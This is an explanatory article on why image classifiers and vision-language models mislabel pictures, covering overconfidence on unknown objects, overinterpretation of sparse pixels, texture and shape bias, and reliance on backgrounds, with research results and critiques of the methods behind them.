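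The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values have a maximum, so it does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the values back into the valid range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images. The theorem also does not cover vision transformers, because attention is not piecewise linear.

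They then trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, including noise they had altered to raise the networks' confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On photographs of house numbers it fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small pictures with other classes, it stayed at 76.4%. The training thus solved the problem for inputs unlike any photograph, but not for ordinary photographs of objects outside the network's classes, such as a chinchilla.

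### ImageNet-O and the detection of unknown objects

Softmax probabilities divide 100% among the listed classes, so "hamster, 90%" means at most that hamster is by far the most likely class if the picture shows something on the list. Confidence could still be useful if it were usually lower for unlisted objects, and ImageNet-O tests whether it is in difficult cases.

Earlier tests of ImageNet classifiers used textures, scenes or synthetic blobs as unknown inputs, but these differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides their content. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted pictures in the same style that showed different objects. They removed the standard 1,000 classes from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered in the same way, and kept photographs that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus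 rex*, which resembles the standard class "triceratops".

The test mixes these 2,000 photographs of unknown objects with 10,000 validation photographs from 200 listed classes, and ranks them all from lowest to highest confidence. If the classifier were less confident about unknown objects, they would be concentrated at the top of the ranking. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision as the cut-off moves down the list. Precision is the share of photographs above the cut-off that show unknown objects. A random ranking has a precision of about 2,000/12,000 at every cut-off, which gives a score of 16.67%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and one with every unknown object at the bottom would score about 9%.

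ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating these unknown objects from known ones. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1%, and the best network in the comparison, the transformer DeiT-base, scored 24.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding a separate output for confidence (14.3%) and training the network to also recognise how far a picture had been rotated (16.2%). Using the highest logit instead of the highest probability made little difference.

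These scores apply only to photographs selected because a ResNet-50 was confident about them. Without such a selection, confidence gives some indication of whether a picture belongs to a class the network was trained on. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 was more confident about the CIFAR-10 picture in 86% of random pairs of one CIFAR-10 and one CIFAR-100 picture.

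ImageNet-O also contains mistakes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 of its photographs and found an object from a listed class in 20.2% of those they could judge. Some categories overlap by definition, such as "pickle" and "cucumber". In other photographs the listed object is in the background, and a strong classifier loses points for recognising it. These mistakes can't explain a score at chance level, because the score would have been far higher if confidence had been enough to flag the other four-fifths of the photographs.

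Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test, NINCO, with 5,879 photographs in 64 classes outside the ImageNet-1K list, and checked each photograph for objects on that list. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes ImageNet-O as a valuable benchmark, but also lists NINCO.

### Confident labels from 5% of the pixels

If a classifier can recognise a class from one feature, it should stay confident when most of the picture is missing. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They masked each picture's pixels step by step, always choosing those whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% remained, or about 51 of 1,024 pixels.

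An 18-layer ResNet correctly labelled 94.8% of CIFAR-10 images reduced to 5% of their pixels, almost the same as its 95.2% on whole images, and was on average slightly more confident about the reduced images. Four people who tried to classify such reduced images got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of the image that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence.

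The remaining pixels may carry real statistical information about the class, even if people can't see it. Carter and colleagues support this view with an experiment in which new networks trained on the remnants alone classified 95.0% of the test remnants correctly. On ImageNet, networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for an Inception v3 trained on whole photographs.

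This experiment probably overstates how much information the pixels contain. A trained network guided their selection towards the class it predicted, so the positions of the remaining pixels could themselves reveal the label. Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem, and networks trained and tested on a random 5% of pixels still classified 51% of images correctly. The objection is therefore sound, but the random-pixel result accounts for only part of the 95%.

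Even if the pixels contain real information, the classifier isn't necessarily safe to use on other collections, which may lack the same pattern. The reduced images are also unlike any picture the original network saw in training, so its confidence on them shows that the remaining pixels are sufficient, but not that it ignores the others in a whole picture. There is some evidence of a link with ordinary errors, however, since networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on pictures they misclassified than on those they classified correctly.

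Averaging the logits of several networks, which tend to rely on different pixels, increased the number of pixels the networks needed. Deleting a random 20% of pixels from every picture during training and testing did too. For the 18-layer ResNet, the deletion lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it on artificially corrupted ones from 75.1% to 80.4%.

### Finer labels, abstention and detectors

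Adding classes helps most directly with unlisted objects. The Galápagos fur seal is not among ImageNet's standard classes, and classifiers often call it a sea lion. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K identified it as a fur seal in 92% of photographs and as a sea lion in 6%, so a network with a label for the fur seal could usually distinguish it from a sea lion. New classes can also reduce overgeneralisation, as the brackets would in the example above. But a longer list still omits some objects and contains more pairs of similar classes that a classifier can confuse.

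Abstention withholds the label when confidence is low, without changing the list of classes. This suits fine-grained errors where the classifier splits its probability between two breeds. It does little when the classifier confidently labels an unknown object, and a strict threshold also rejects many correct labels. For the two classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues used as an illustration, the threshold had to be set at only 38% confidence to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

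Detectors of unknown objects often use the features before the last layer as well. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, measures how far an image's features lie from the average for each class, taking into account how the features vary together. Combined with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, it had the lowest average error on NINCO. Even so, when set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, it also accepted many unknown objects as known:

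| Unlisted object | Common wrong label | Share accepted as known |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | "Sea lion" | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | "Barn spider" | 91% |
| Doughnut | "Bagel" | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | "Burrito" | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | "Carbonara" | 69% |

People might struggle with the seal and the spider, but probably not with the doughnut. Detectors can also fail on very easy inputs. With the convolutional network ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black image as a known object, while simple softmax confidence rejected all of them. A detector's performance depends heavily on the network behind it, and a good average score is weak evidence that it will handle a particular kind of input well.

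### Fine-grained recognition in vision-language models

Vision-language models that answer in free text can write "chinchilla" without being given it as an option. However, *FIKA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of fine-grained knowledge, notes that most fine-grained benchmarks still use a closed set of classes. Current results therefore mainly measure confusion between similar classes, and are less informative about how models name objects outside that set.

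This confusion is common in CLIP. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) sorted one CLIP model's ImageNet errors by whether the image regions behind each wrong label lay on the object or the background. For errors based on the object, GPT-4o judged whether the predicted and correct classes looked alike. Confusion between similar classes, such as calling a chimpanzee a siamang, accounted for 46.6% of the errors. This share depends on GPT-4o's similarity judgements, so it is not directly comparable with the expert panel's 64% for ViT-3B.

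Attaching a language model to an image encoder can make fine-grained recognition worse. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 models on ImageNet, flowers, pets and food. Each question offered the correct label and the four wrong ones that a separate CLIP model had rated as most similar to the picture. Molmo scored 68.4%, while its image encoder alone scored 86.7%. The best model, Qwen2-VL, scored 4.6 points below its encoder. These are relatively small models from before 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

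Ghosh and colleagues also trained variants of one model to find out which changes affect its scores. A better language model raised fine-grained and general scores by about 7.5 points each. A better image encoder raised the fine-grained score by 4.5 points and the general score by only 1.2, if the model was first trained on captions. Updating the language model during caption training, as well as the layer connecting it to the encoder, added another 5.5 points to the fine-grained score.

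Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tested newer models and measured how accuracy falls as the classes become more alike. They gave InternVL3, an open model from 2025, multiple-choice questions about bird photographs:

| Choice between | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biological classes | Bird or insect | 99.76% |
| Genera | Albatross or gull | 90.75% |
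| Species in one genus | Black-footed or Laysan albatross | 61.18% |

InternVL3 scored 62.48% on yes-or-no questions about species, where guessing would give 50%. A system built on such a model would be much more reliable if it gave a broader answer, such as "albatross", when it could not identify the species. Some fine-grained tasks are easier for the model. InternVL3 scored 92% on multiple-choice questions about dog breeds, and the newer Qwen3-VL scored 96%.

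In some domains, the image features separate the classes, but the model fails to connect those features with the class names. A simple classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on Qwen3-VL's image features for aircraft in remote sensing images reached 96.0%. When Qwen3-VL answered multiple-choice questions about the same kind of image, it scored 71.3%, although it had fewer options. The researchers attribute the gap to the scarcity of such specialised categories in the training data.

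Training on finer labels narrows these gaps, but adding them after general training can weaken other abilities. When Yu and colleagues added fine-grained data at that point, the model's score on a document-reading test fell from 42.4% to 20.4%. Mixing the fine-grained data into general training from the start gave similar fine-grained accuracy and kept the document score at 41.1%.

Text in the prompt can also outweigh the picture in vision-language models, a source of error that image-only classifiers lack. Yu and colleagues added a false hint to their questions, such as that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL on yes-or-no questions about birds fell from 71.5% to 28.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, it fell only from 74.0% to 63.0%.

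## Reliance on texture and colour

Hendrycks and colleagues got the correct label for the "banana" photograph by altering its colours. They altered the whole picture, so the result can't show whether the misleading colour was on the object or beside it. In an early version of their paper, networks also labelled a dragonfly "banana", presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. In the same version, a ResNet-50 labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the photograph showed no pumpkin or carved face. A network this confident when the predicted object's shape is absent probably relies on something smaller, such as a patch of colour or a surface pattern.

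### Classifying from small patches

ResNet-50 calculates logits in a way that suits such patterns. Wrinkled grey skin covers most of an elephant, so a feature that detects it can add evidence for "Indian elephant" at nearly every position on the animal. The outline crosses fewer positions, and the network can detect it only by combining parts that are far apart.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images from local patterns alone. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of the 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, which cover a single position and so do not widen the receptive field. Each final feature therefore depends on a square patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A BagNet averages the evidence over all positions, as ResNet-50 does,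 but has no information about how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a complete bicycle would.

BagNets still did well on ImageNet. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring ones for 87.6% of the photographs (top-5 accuracy). With patches 17 pixels wide, each covering about 0.6% of the picture, top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, the same as AlexNet's.

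Each patch contributes separately, so the ones that mislead the network are easy to find. BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, since anglers in the training photographs hold up their catch. They recognised book jackets by their text and confused them with printed T-shirts and websites. In one photograph of a cleaver, the edges of some cucumber pieces looked enough like a green apple to produce the label "Granny Smith". The convolutional network VGG-16 also misclassified this photograph.

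Brendel and Bethge then looked for the same behaviour in ordinary networks. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps the statistics of local features but destroys the overall layout. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, so they tested these by covering the 100 small squares, 13% of the picture, that the 33-pixel BagNet rated most important. ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class dropped to 29%. When they chose the squares with methods that analyse ResNet-50 itself, the lowest average was 38%.

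ResNet-50 depends on many of the same patches as a BagNet. But in another test, deeper networks responded more than VGG-16 to combinations of distant parts, and a BagNet cannot respond to such combinations. BagNets show that local patterns are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but a network that can also use shape might still rely more on shape.

### Cat outlines with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture by making pictures in which the two indicate different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. All four networks in the study had classified every photograph correctly. The researchers then used a style-transfer algorithm to combine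 objects with textures, for example a cat with elephant skin. The algorithm adjusts a picture until its layout matches the object photograph and the statistics of its local features match the texture photograph.

Ten people and the four networks classified 1,280 of these images. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, with the instruction that there was no right or wrong answer. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

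shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9%, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

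The shape bias formula leaves out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a replication in which ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%. Its shape bias of 19.5% is therefore based on only 60% of the images.

### Changing the preference through training

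Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learn textures because ImageNet doesn't require anything more. They built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. The object keeps its outline and label, but its texture no longer predicts the class. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches, trained and tested on these pictures, had a top-5 accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylized pictures, so it must have learned to use larger structures. Training on them also raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%.

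This result shows that the architecture does not force a network to prefer texture. The practical benefit is less clear. Training on stylised pictures alone reduced top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary photographs gave 76.7%, slightly above the original figure. On the standard set of 15 artificial corruptions, the network with the 81% shape bias had a corruption error of 77.3, marginally worse than the ordinary network's 76.7, while the network trained on both kinds had 69.3. More varied training may therefore explain the improved resistance to noise and other distortions better than shape bias, which Geirhos and colleagues credit. On ImageNet-A, stylised training added almost nothing.

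Hermann and colleagues also found that convolutional networks can easily learn shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, using either the large or the small letter as the label. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the preference for texture must come from the way networks are trained on ImageNet.

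Cropping turned out to be one cause. In standard training, a random crop can cover as little as 8% of the photograph, which often cuts off most of the outline but leaves plenty of texture. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. They then went back to random crops and added other changes one after another:

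| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + random colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent distortions | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Colour distortion and blur raised the shape bias by 11 points without reducing accuracy. The larger increases reduced it, which suggests that texture is useful for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes, which have hardly any texture, rose from 22.4% to 30.5% over the whole series.

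### The Texture Association Value

Cue-conflict images are artificial, and their designers chose the textures in advance. *Explorations in Texture Learning* (Hoak and McDaniel, 2024) examined which textures a network had learned and whether these explain its errors on real photographs. Hoak and McDaniel showed 5,640 pictures of textures to a ResNet-50 and recorded its labels. As expected, it labelled most of the honeycombed textures "honeycomb" (73.1%). It also labelled 24.8% of the dotted ones "bib", and the training photographs included several bibs with dots. It labelled scaly textures "honeycomb" most often (13.5%), and no fish or reptile was among the three most common labels.

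Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, developed these percentages into the Texture Association Value (TAV). They used 362,880 computer-generated pictures of 56 textures. If N_ij is the number of pictures of texture i that the network labels as object j, the value has four factors:

TAV_ij = PT_ij × (1 − TH_i) × PO_ij × (1 − OH_j)

- PT_ij is N_ij divided by the total for texture i, the share of this texture's pictures that get the label j.
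- TH_i is the entropy of texture i's labels, −Σ_j PT_ij log PT_ij. It is zero if all pictures of the texture get the same label and grows as the labels spread over more objects.
- PO_ij is N_ij divided by the total for object j, the share of this object's predictions that come from texture i.
- OH_j is the entropy of those shares, −Σ_i PO_ij log PO_ij. It is high if many different textures lead to the label j.

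The value is therefore high only if the texture leads mainly to one object and the object's label comes mainly from that texture. In this invented example, a network with two labels classifies 100 pictures of each of two textures:

| Texture | Labelled "honeycomb" | Labelled "bib" | TAV for "honeycomb" | TAV for "bib" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | 90 | 10 | 0.068 | 0.003 |
| Dotted | 30 | 70 | 0.002 | 0.033 |

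For the top left pair, PT is 90/100 and PO is 90/120. With logarithms to base 2, TH is 0.469 and OH is 0.811, so the value is 0.9 × 0.531 × 0.75 × 0.189, or 0.068. The definition doesn't specify the logarithm's base, which matters with 1,000 labels. With natural logarithms, TH could reach 6.9, and if 1 − TH and 1 − OH were both negative, their product would give a positive association. Scaling each entropy so that its maximum is 1 avoids this.

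Hoak and colleagues assign a texture to a real photograph by comparing the network's probabilities for it with each row of TAV values in the table. They choose the texture whose row has the highest cosine similarity to those probabilities. Suppose the network in the example gives a photograph 80% for "honeycomb" and 20% for "bib". The similarity is 0.98 with the honeycombed row and 0.29 with the dotted row, so the photograph counts as honeycombed.

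Hoak and colleagues define a class's dominant texture as the most frequent texture among its ImageNet validation photographs. Networks were up to 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs with their class's dominant texture than on the others. In ImageNet-A, more than 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. In up to 60%, the texture matched the dominant one for the predicted class instead. The researchers conclude that texture bias explains why networks misclassify ImageNet-A photographs.

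The method can't support that conclusion, because the texture comes from the same output as the error. If a network misclassifies a smooth grey bucket as a honeycomb with 80% confidence, the bucket counts as honeycombed, even if the network responded to its shape or to the background. The filter for ImageNet-A allowed at most 15% confidence in the true class, so the outputs for these photographs will usually resemble the row of some other class's texture. One would also expect a mismatch rate above 90% without any link to texture, since randomly assigning one of 56 equally common textures would produce a mismatch in 98% of cases.

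The same problem affects the accuracy gap on ordinary photographs. Most photographs of an easy class get the correct label and therefore similar outputs, which determine the dominant texture. A misclassified photograph has a different output and tends to get a different texture for that reason alone.

Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against human judgement. Ten graduate students each viewed 200 photographs and chose the best description of each from the assigned texture and three random alternatives. They chose the assigned texture in 61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The assigned textures therefore contain some real information. But the photographs came from the ImageNet validation set, which the network mostly classifies correctly. When a network correctly recognises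 a woolly dog, a texture inferred from the label will usually fit the picture. The check provides little evidence about misclassified photographs, where the inferred texture may belong to an object that isn't there.

Texture may still cause many of these errors. The ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 labels "honeycomb", for example, look strikingly alike. To test this properly, researchers could ask people to name the textures in ImageNet-A photographs without using the network's output, or change only the texture and see whether the label changes. The TAV remains useful for finding associations, such as dots with bibs, which researchers can then check in the training data.

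### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the cue-conflict result itself. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that averages over positions gets evidence from the texture in more places. The texture also retains colours and bits of outline. In the original experiment, people responded by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

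Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They shuffled the tiles of a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and those of a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts. A filter that smooths fine detail but preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each one's accuracy on the original photographs:

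| | Overall shape disrupted | Shapes of parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training produces a large improvement with the same architecture, which is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' view that the preference for texture isn't built in.

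The comparison between local shape and texture is weaker, because the shuffle removed more shape than the smoothing filter removed texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture in ImageNet photographs, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also breaks up most of the 33-pixel patches that a BagNet uses. The shuffled tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible patches fit inside one. A network that depended entirely on such patches could therefore lose accuracy too.

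The experiments show that small patterns matter a great deal, and part of the disagreement is over whether to call a beak or the edge of a wheel "texture". Geirhos and colleagues made their "bottle" texture from a photograph of many bottles side by side, which contains plenty of what Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when images were cut into a 3 by 3 grid and the tiles shuffled, which fits the earlier finding that it makes little use of overall shape.

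The choice of test photographs also limits how far the results apply to ImageNet-A. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose the validation photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Such photographs often contain several good cues, so a network can lose one and still classify them correctly. ImageNet-A consists of misclassified photographs, in which the cues may conflict.

This may also explain why colour decided the label of the "banana" photograph but seems unimportant in the table. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised objects on a white background equally well in greyscale. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed the other two cues and left only colour, networks lost almost all their accuracy. Colour alone is rarely enough, but it can decide the label when the other evidence is weak or points to several classes. The importance of colour and texture also depends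 on the type of image. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on colour medical images lost much more accuracy in greyscale, and networks for remote sensing images were the most sensitive to a loss of texture.

### Shape and texture in recent models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the correct shape for only 4% of these images and the correct texture for 21%. They therefore made separate pictures of pure shapes, such as an hourglass, and pure textures, such as brain coral. A network's score for each picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct label, so second place scores 0.5. Texture accounted for 0.49 of the sum of ResNet-50's average shape and texture scores, compared with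 a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The two figures are compatible. A score of 0.49 means that ResNet-50 recognises either cue about equally well when it appears alone, in classes chosen because that cue is distinctive, but the network can still classify by texture when the two cues conflict. Kim and colleagues also found that, among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those that recognised both cues better were more accurate on ImageNet. Making a network ignore texture may therefore be the wrong aim.

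Vision-language models seem closer to people in how they use shape. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, CLIP came closest to the human results overall, with 75.8% against people's 76.3% when the shapes of parts were disrupted. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in all three versions of OpenCLIP, while the cue-conflict images showed a clear preference in only one. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on small cue-conflict images, ordinary image encoders mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape.

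Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, even though DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without captions. Larger and more varied training sets may therefore contribute as much as language does. These experiments tested only image encoders, and an encoder's preference for shape need not carry over to models that answer in free text. Molmo's results on similar classes showed that a model with a language model attached can do much worse than its encoder.

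## Backgrounds and companion objects treated as evidence for a class

The misleading cues that Hendrycks and colleagues noticed included backgrounds (wood for nails, snow for shovels, leafy branches for capuchins) and companion objects (feeders for hummingbirds, dumpsters for garbage trucks). These associations probably hold in most of the training photographs, so a classifier that uses them will usually score higher than one that doesn't. They cause errors in photographs where they don't hold.

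### The log-odds of a class

A little probability theory shows how much a background should count. Let o stand for the object's appearance and b for the background, and compare two classes, c and d. Bayes' rule gives P(c | o, b) = P(o, b | c) × P(c) / P(o, b). If appearance and background are independent within each class, P(o, b | c) equals P(o | c) × P(b | c). Dividing the expression for c by the one for d cancels P(o, b), and taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

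log [P(c | o, b) / P(d | o, b)] = log [P(o | c) / P(o | d)] + log [P(b | c) / P(b | d)] + log [P(c) / P(d)]

The three terms are the evidence from the object, the evidence from the background, and the prior, which reflects how common each class is. A positive total favours class c. Treating the object and background as independent is a simplification. For example, snow also changes the light on the object.

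In an invented example, a classifier must tell shovels from dogs, which are equally common, so the prior term is zero. The objects are small and blurred, and they look like the right class only 80% of the time. The object term is therefore log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, in favour of whichever class the object resembles. Snow appears in 60% of the shovel photographs and 5% of the dog photographs. The background term is therefore log(0.60/0.05), or 2.48 in favour of "shovel", when there is snow, and log(0.40/0.95), or −0.87, when there isn't.

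Snow outweighs the object, so every photograph with snow gets the label "shovel". Without snow, the object decides.

| Source of the test photographs | Accuracy using the object alone | Accuracy using object and background |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the training photographs | 80% | 84% |
| A ski resort, where 60% of dog photographs also show snow | 80% | 62% |

The rule correctly labels 84% of photographs like those in training, and no other rule with the same information would do better. At the ski resort, it mislabels every dog in the snow and labels only 32% of the dogs there correctly. Better training on the same photographs would not prevent this, because they give no reason to ignore the snow.

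### A dog in the snow

A network's logits follow a similar formula. With softmax, the log-odds of two classes equal the difference between their logits, and each logit is an average over the 49 grid positions plus a constant. Positions on the object supply one term of this difference, positions on the background supply another, and the constants can represent the prior. However, the network adds evidence at every snowy position, while the log-odds rule counts the snow only once.

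Suppose a dog covers 6 of the 49 positions, each with evidence of 20 for "dog". Snow covers the other 43, each with evidence of 3 for "shovel", and all other evidence is zero. "Dog" scores 120/49, or 2.45, and "shovel" scores 129/49, or 2.63, so the label is "shovel". As with the beagle on the lawn, the surroundings determine the label because they cover more positions. If the dog covered one more position and the snow one fewer, "dog" would score 2.86 and "shovel" 2.57, so the label would be "dog".

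Small objects are therefore especially vulnerable. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that in ImageNet, background cues also tend to be stronger when the object is smaller.

### False labels and missed objects

A cue can make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent, and removing the cue can make it miss an object that is present, but the same cue need not have both effects. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that a feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training photographs and that such feeders appear in no other class. The table compares the feeder with a pasture behind a cow. All the percentages except the 15% are invented, and the 0.1% replaces zero to keep the logarithm finite.

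| Cue and class | Share of the class with the cue | Share of other photographs with the cue | Background term if present | Background term if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder, "hummingbird" | 15% | 0.1% | +5.0 | −0.2 |
| Pasture, "cow" | 90% | 10% | +2.2 | −2.2 |

A feeder is strong evidence for a hummingbird, but its absence is only weak evidence against one, because most hummingbird photographs have no feeder. A classifier can therefore label an empty feeder "hummingbird" even though it recognises hummingbirds well in photographs without feeders. A cow photographed away from pasture lacks the evidence the pasture would have added, so the classifier may miss it.

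Accuracy on ordinary test photographs hardly reveals whether a classifier labels an empty feeder as a bird, because test sets organised by class seldom include feeders without birds. Finding such errors requires photographs of the background or companion object alone.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Cows on beaches are a simple example of a missed object. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) submitted photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. It labelled another beach photograph "mammal" but not "cow".

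For a larger test, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which take pictures automatically when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background barely changes, and nobody chooses how to frame the animal. Each place also has its own mix of species, so if one camera mostly records coyotes, the bushes in front of it become evidence for "coyote".

The researchers selected 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images and 15 classes of animal. They trained an Inception v3 network on pictures taken at ten of these locations on even-numbered days. They tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same ten locations and on pictures from nine locations not used in training.

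| Input | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error roughly doubled at new locations, although the region was the same and the overall mix of animals was similar. Cropping halved the errors, but the relative increase at new locations was even larger. Some of the increase must therefore come from things that a crop retains, such as the lighting, the type of flash, the camera angle or the strip of ground around the animal. The network depended on the place, of which the background is only one part. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these pictures, together with pictures from the Serengeti, to test wildlife models.

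Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier, now famous, to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They chose training photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not, to test whether explanations would help people notice a bad classifier. The example shows that a network can learn such a rule, but not that networks commonly do so on ordinary data.

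### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The new background came from the same class in one version and from a random class in another. They also made background-only pictures by covering the box around each object with strips of the surrounding scene.

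| Test pictures | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Pasting reduces accuracy even if the new background suits the object, because it leaves rough edges and other traces. The difference between the second and third rows is therefore the fair measure of background use. It is 6.0 points for the network trained on ImageNet and 14.3 points for the one trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training photographs explained why the ImageNet network relied less on backgrounds. Finer classes reduced the difference by only 2.3 points and more photographs hardly reduced it, so the main reason remains unknown.

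Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40% to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this success came from the objects, because the box covering the object reveals its size. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

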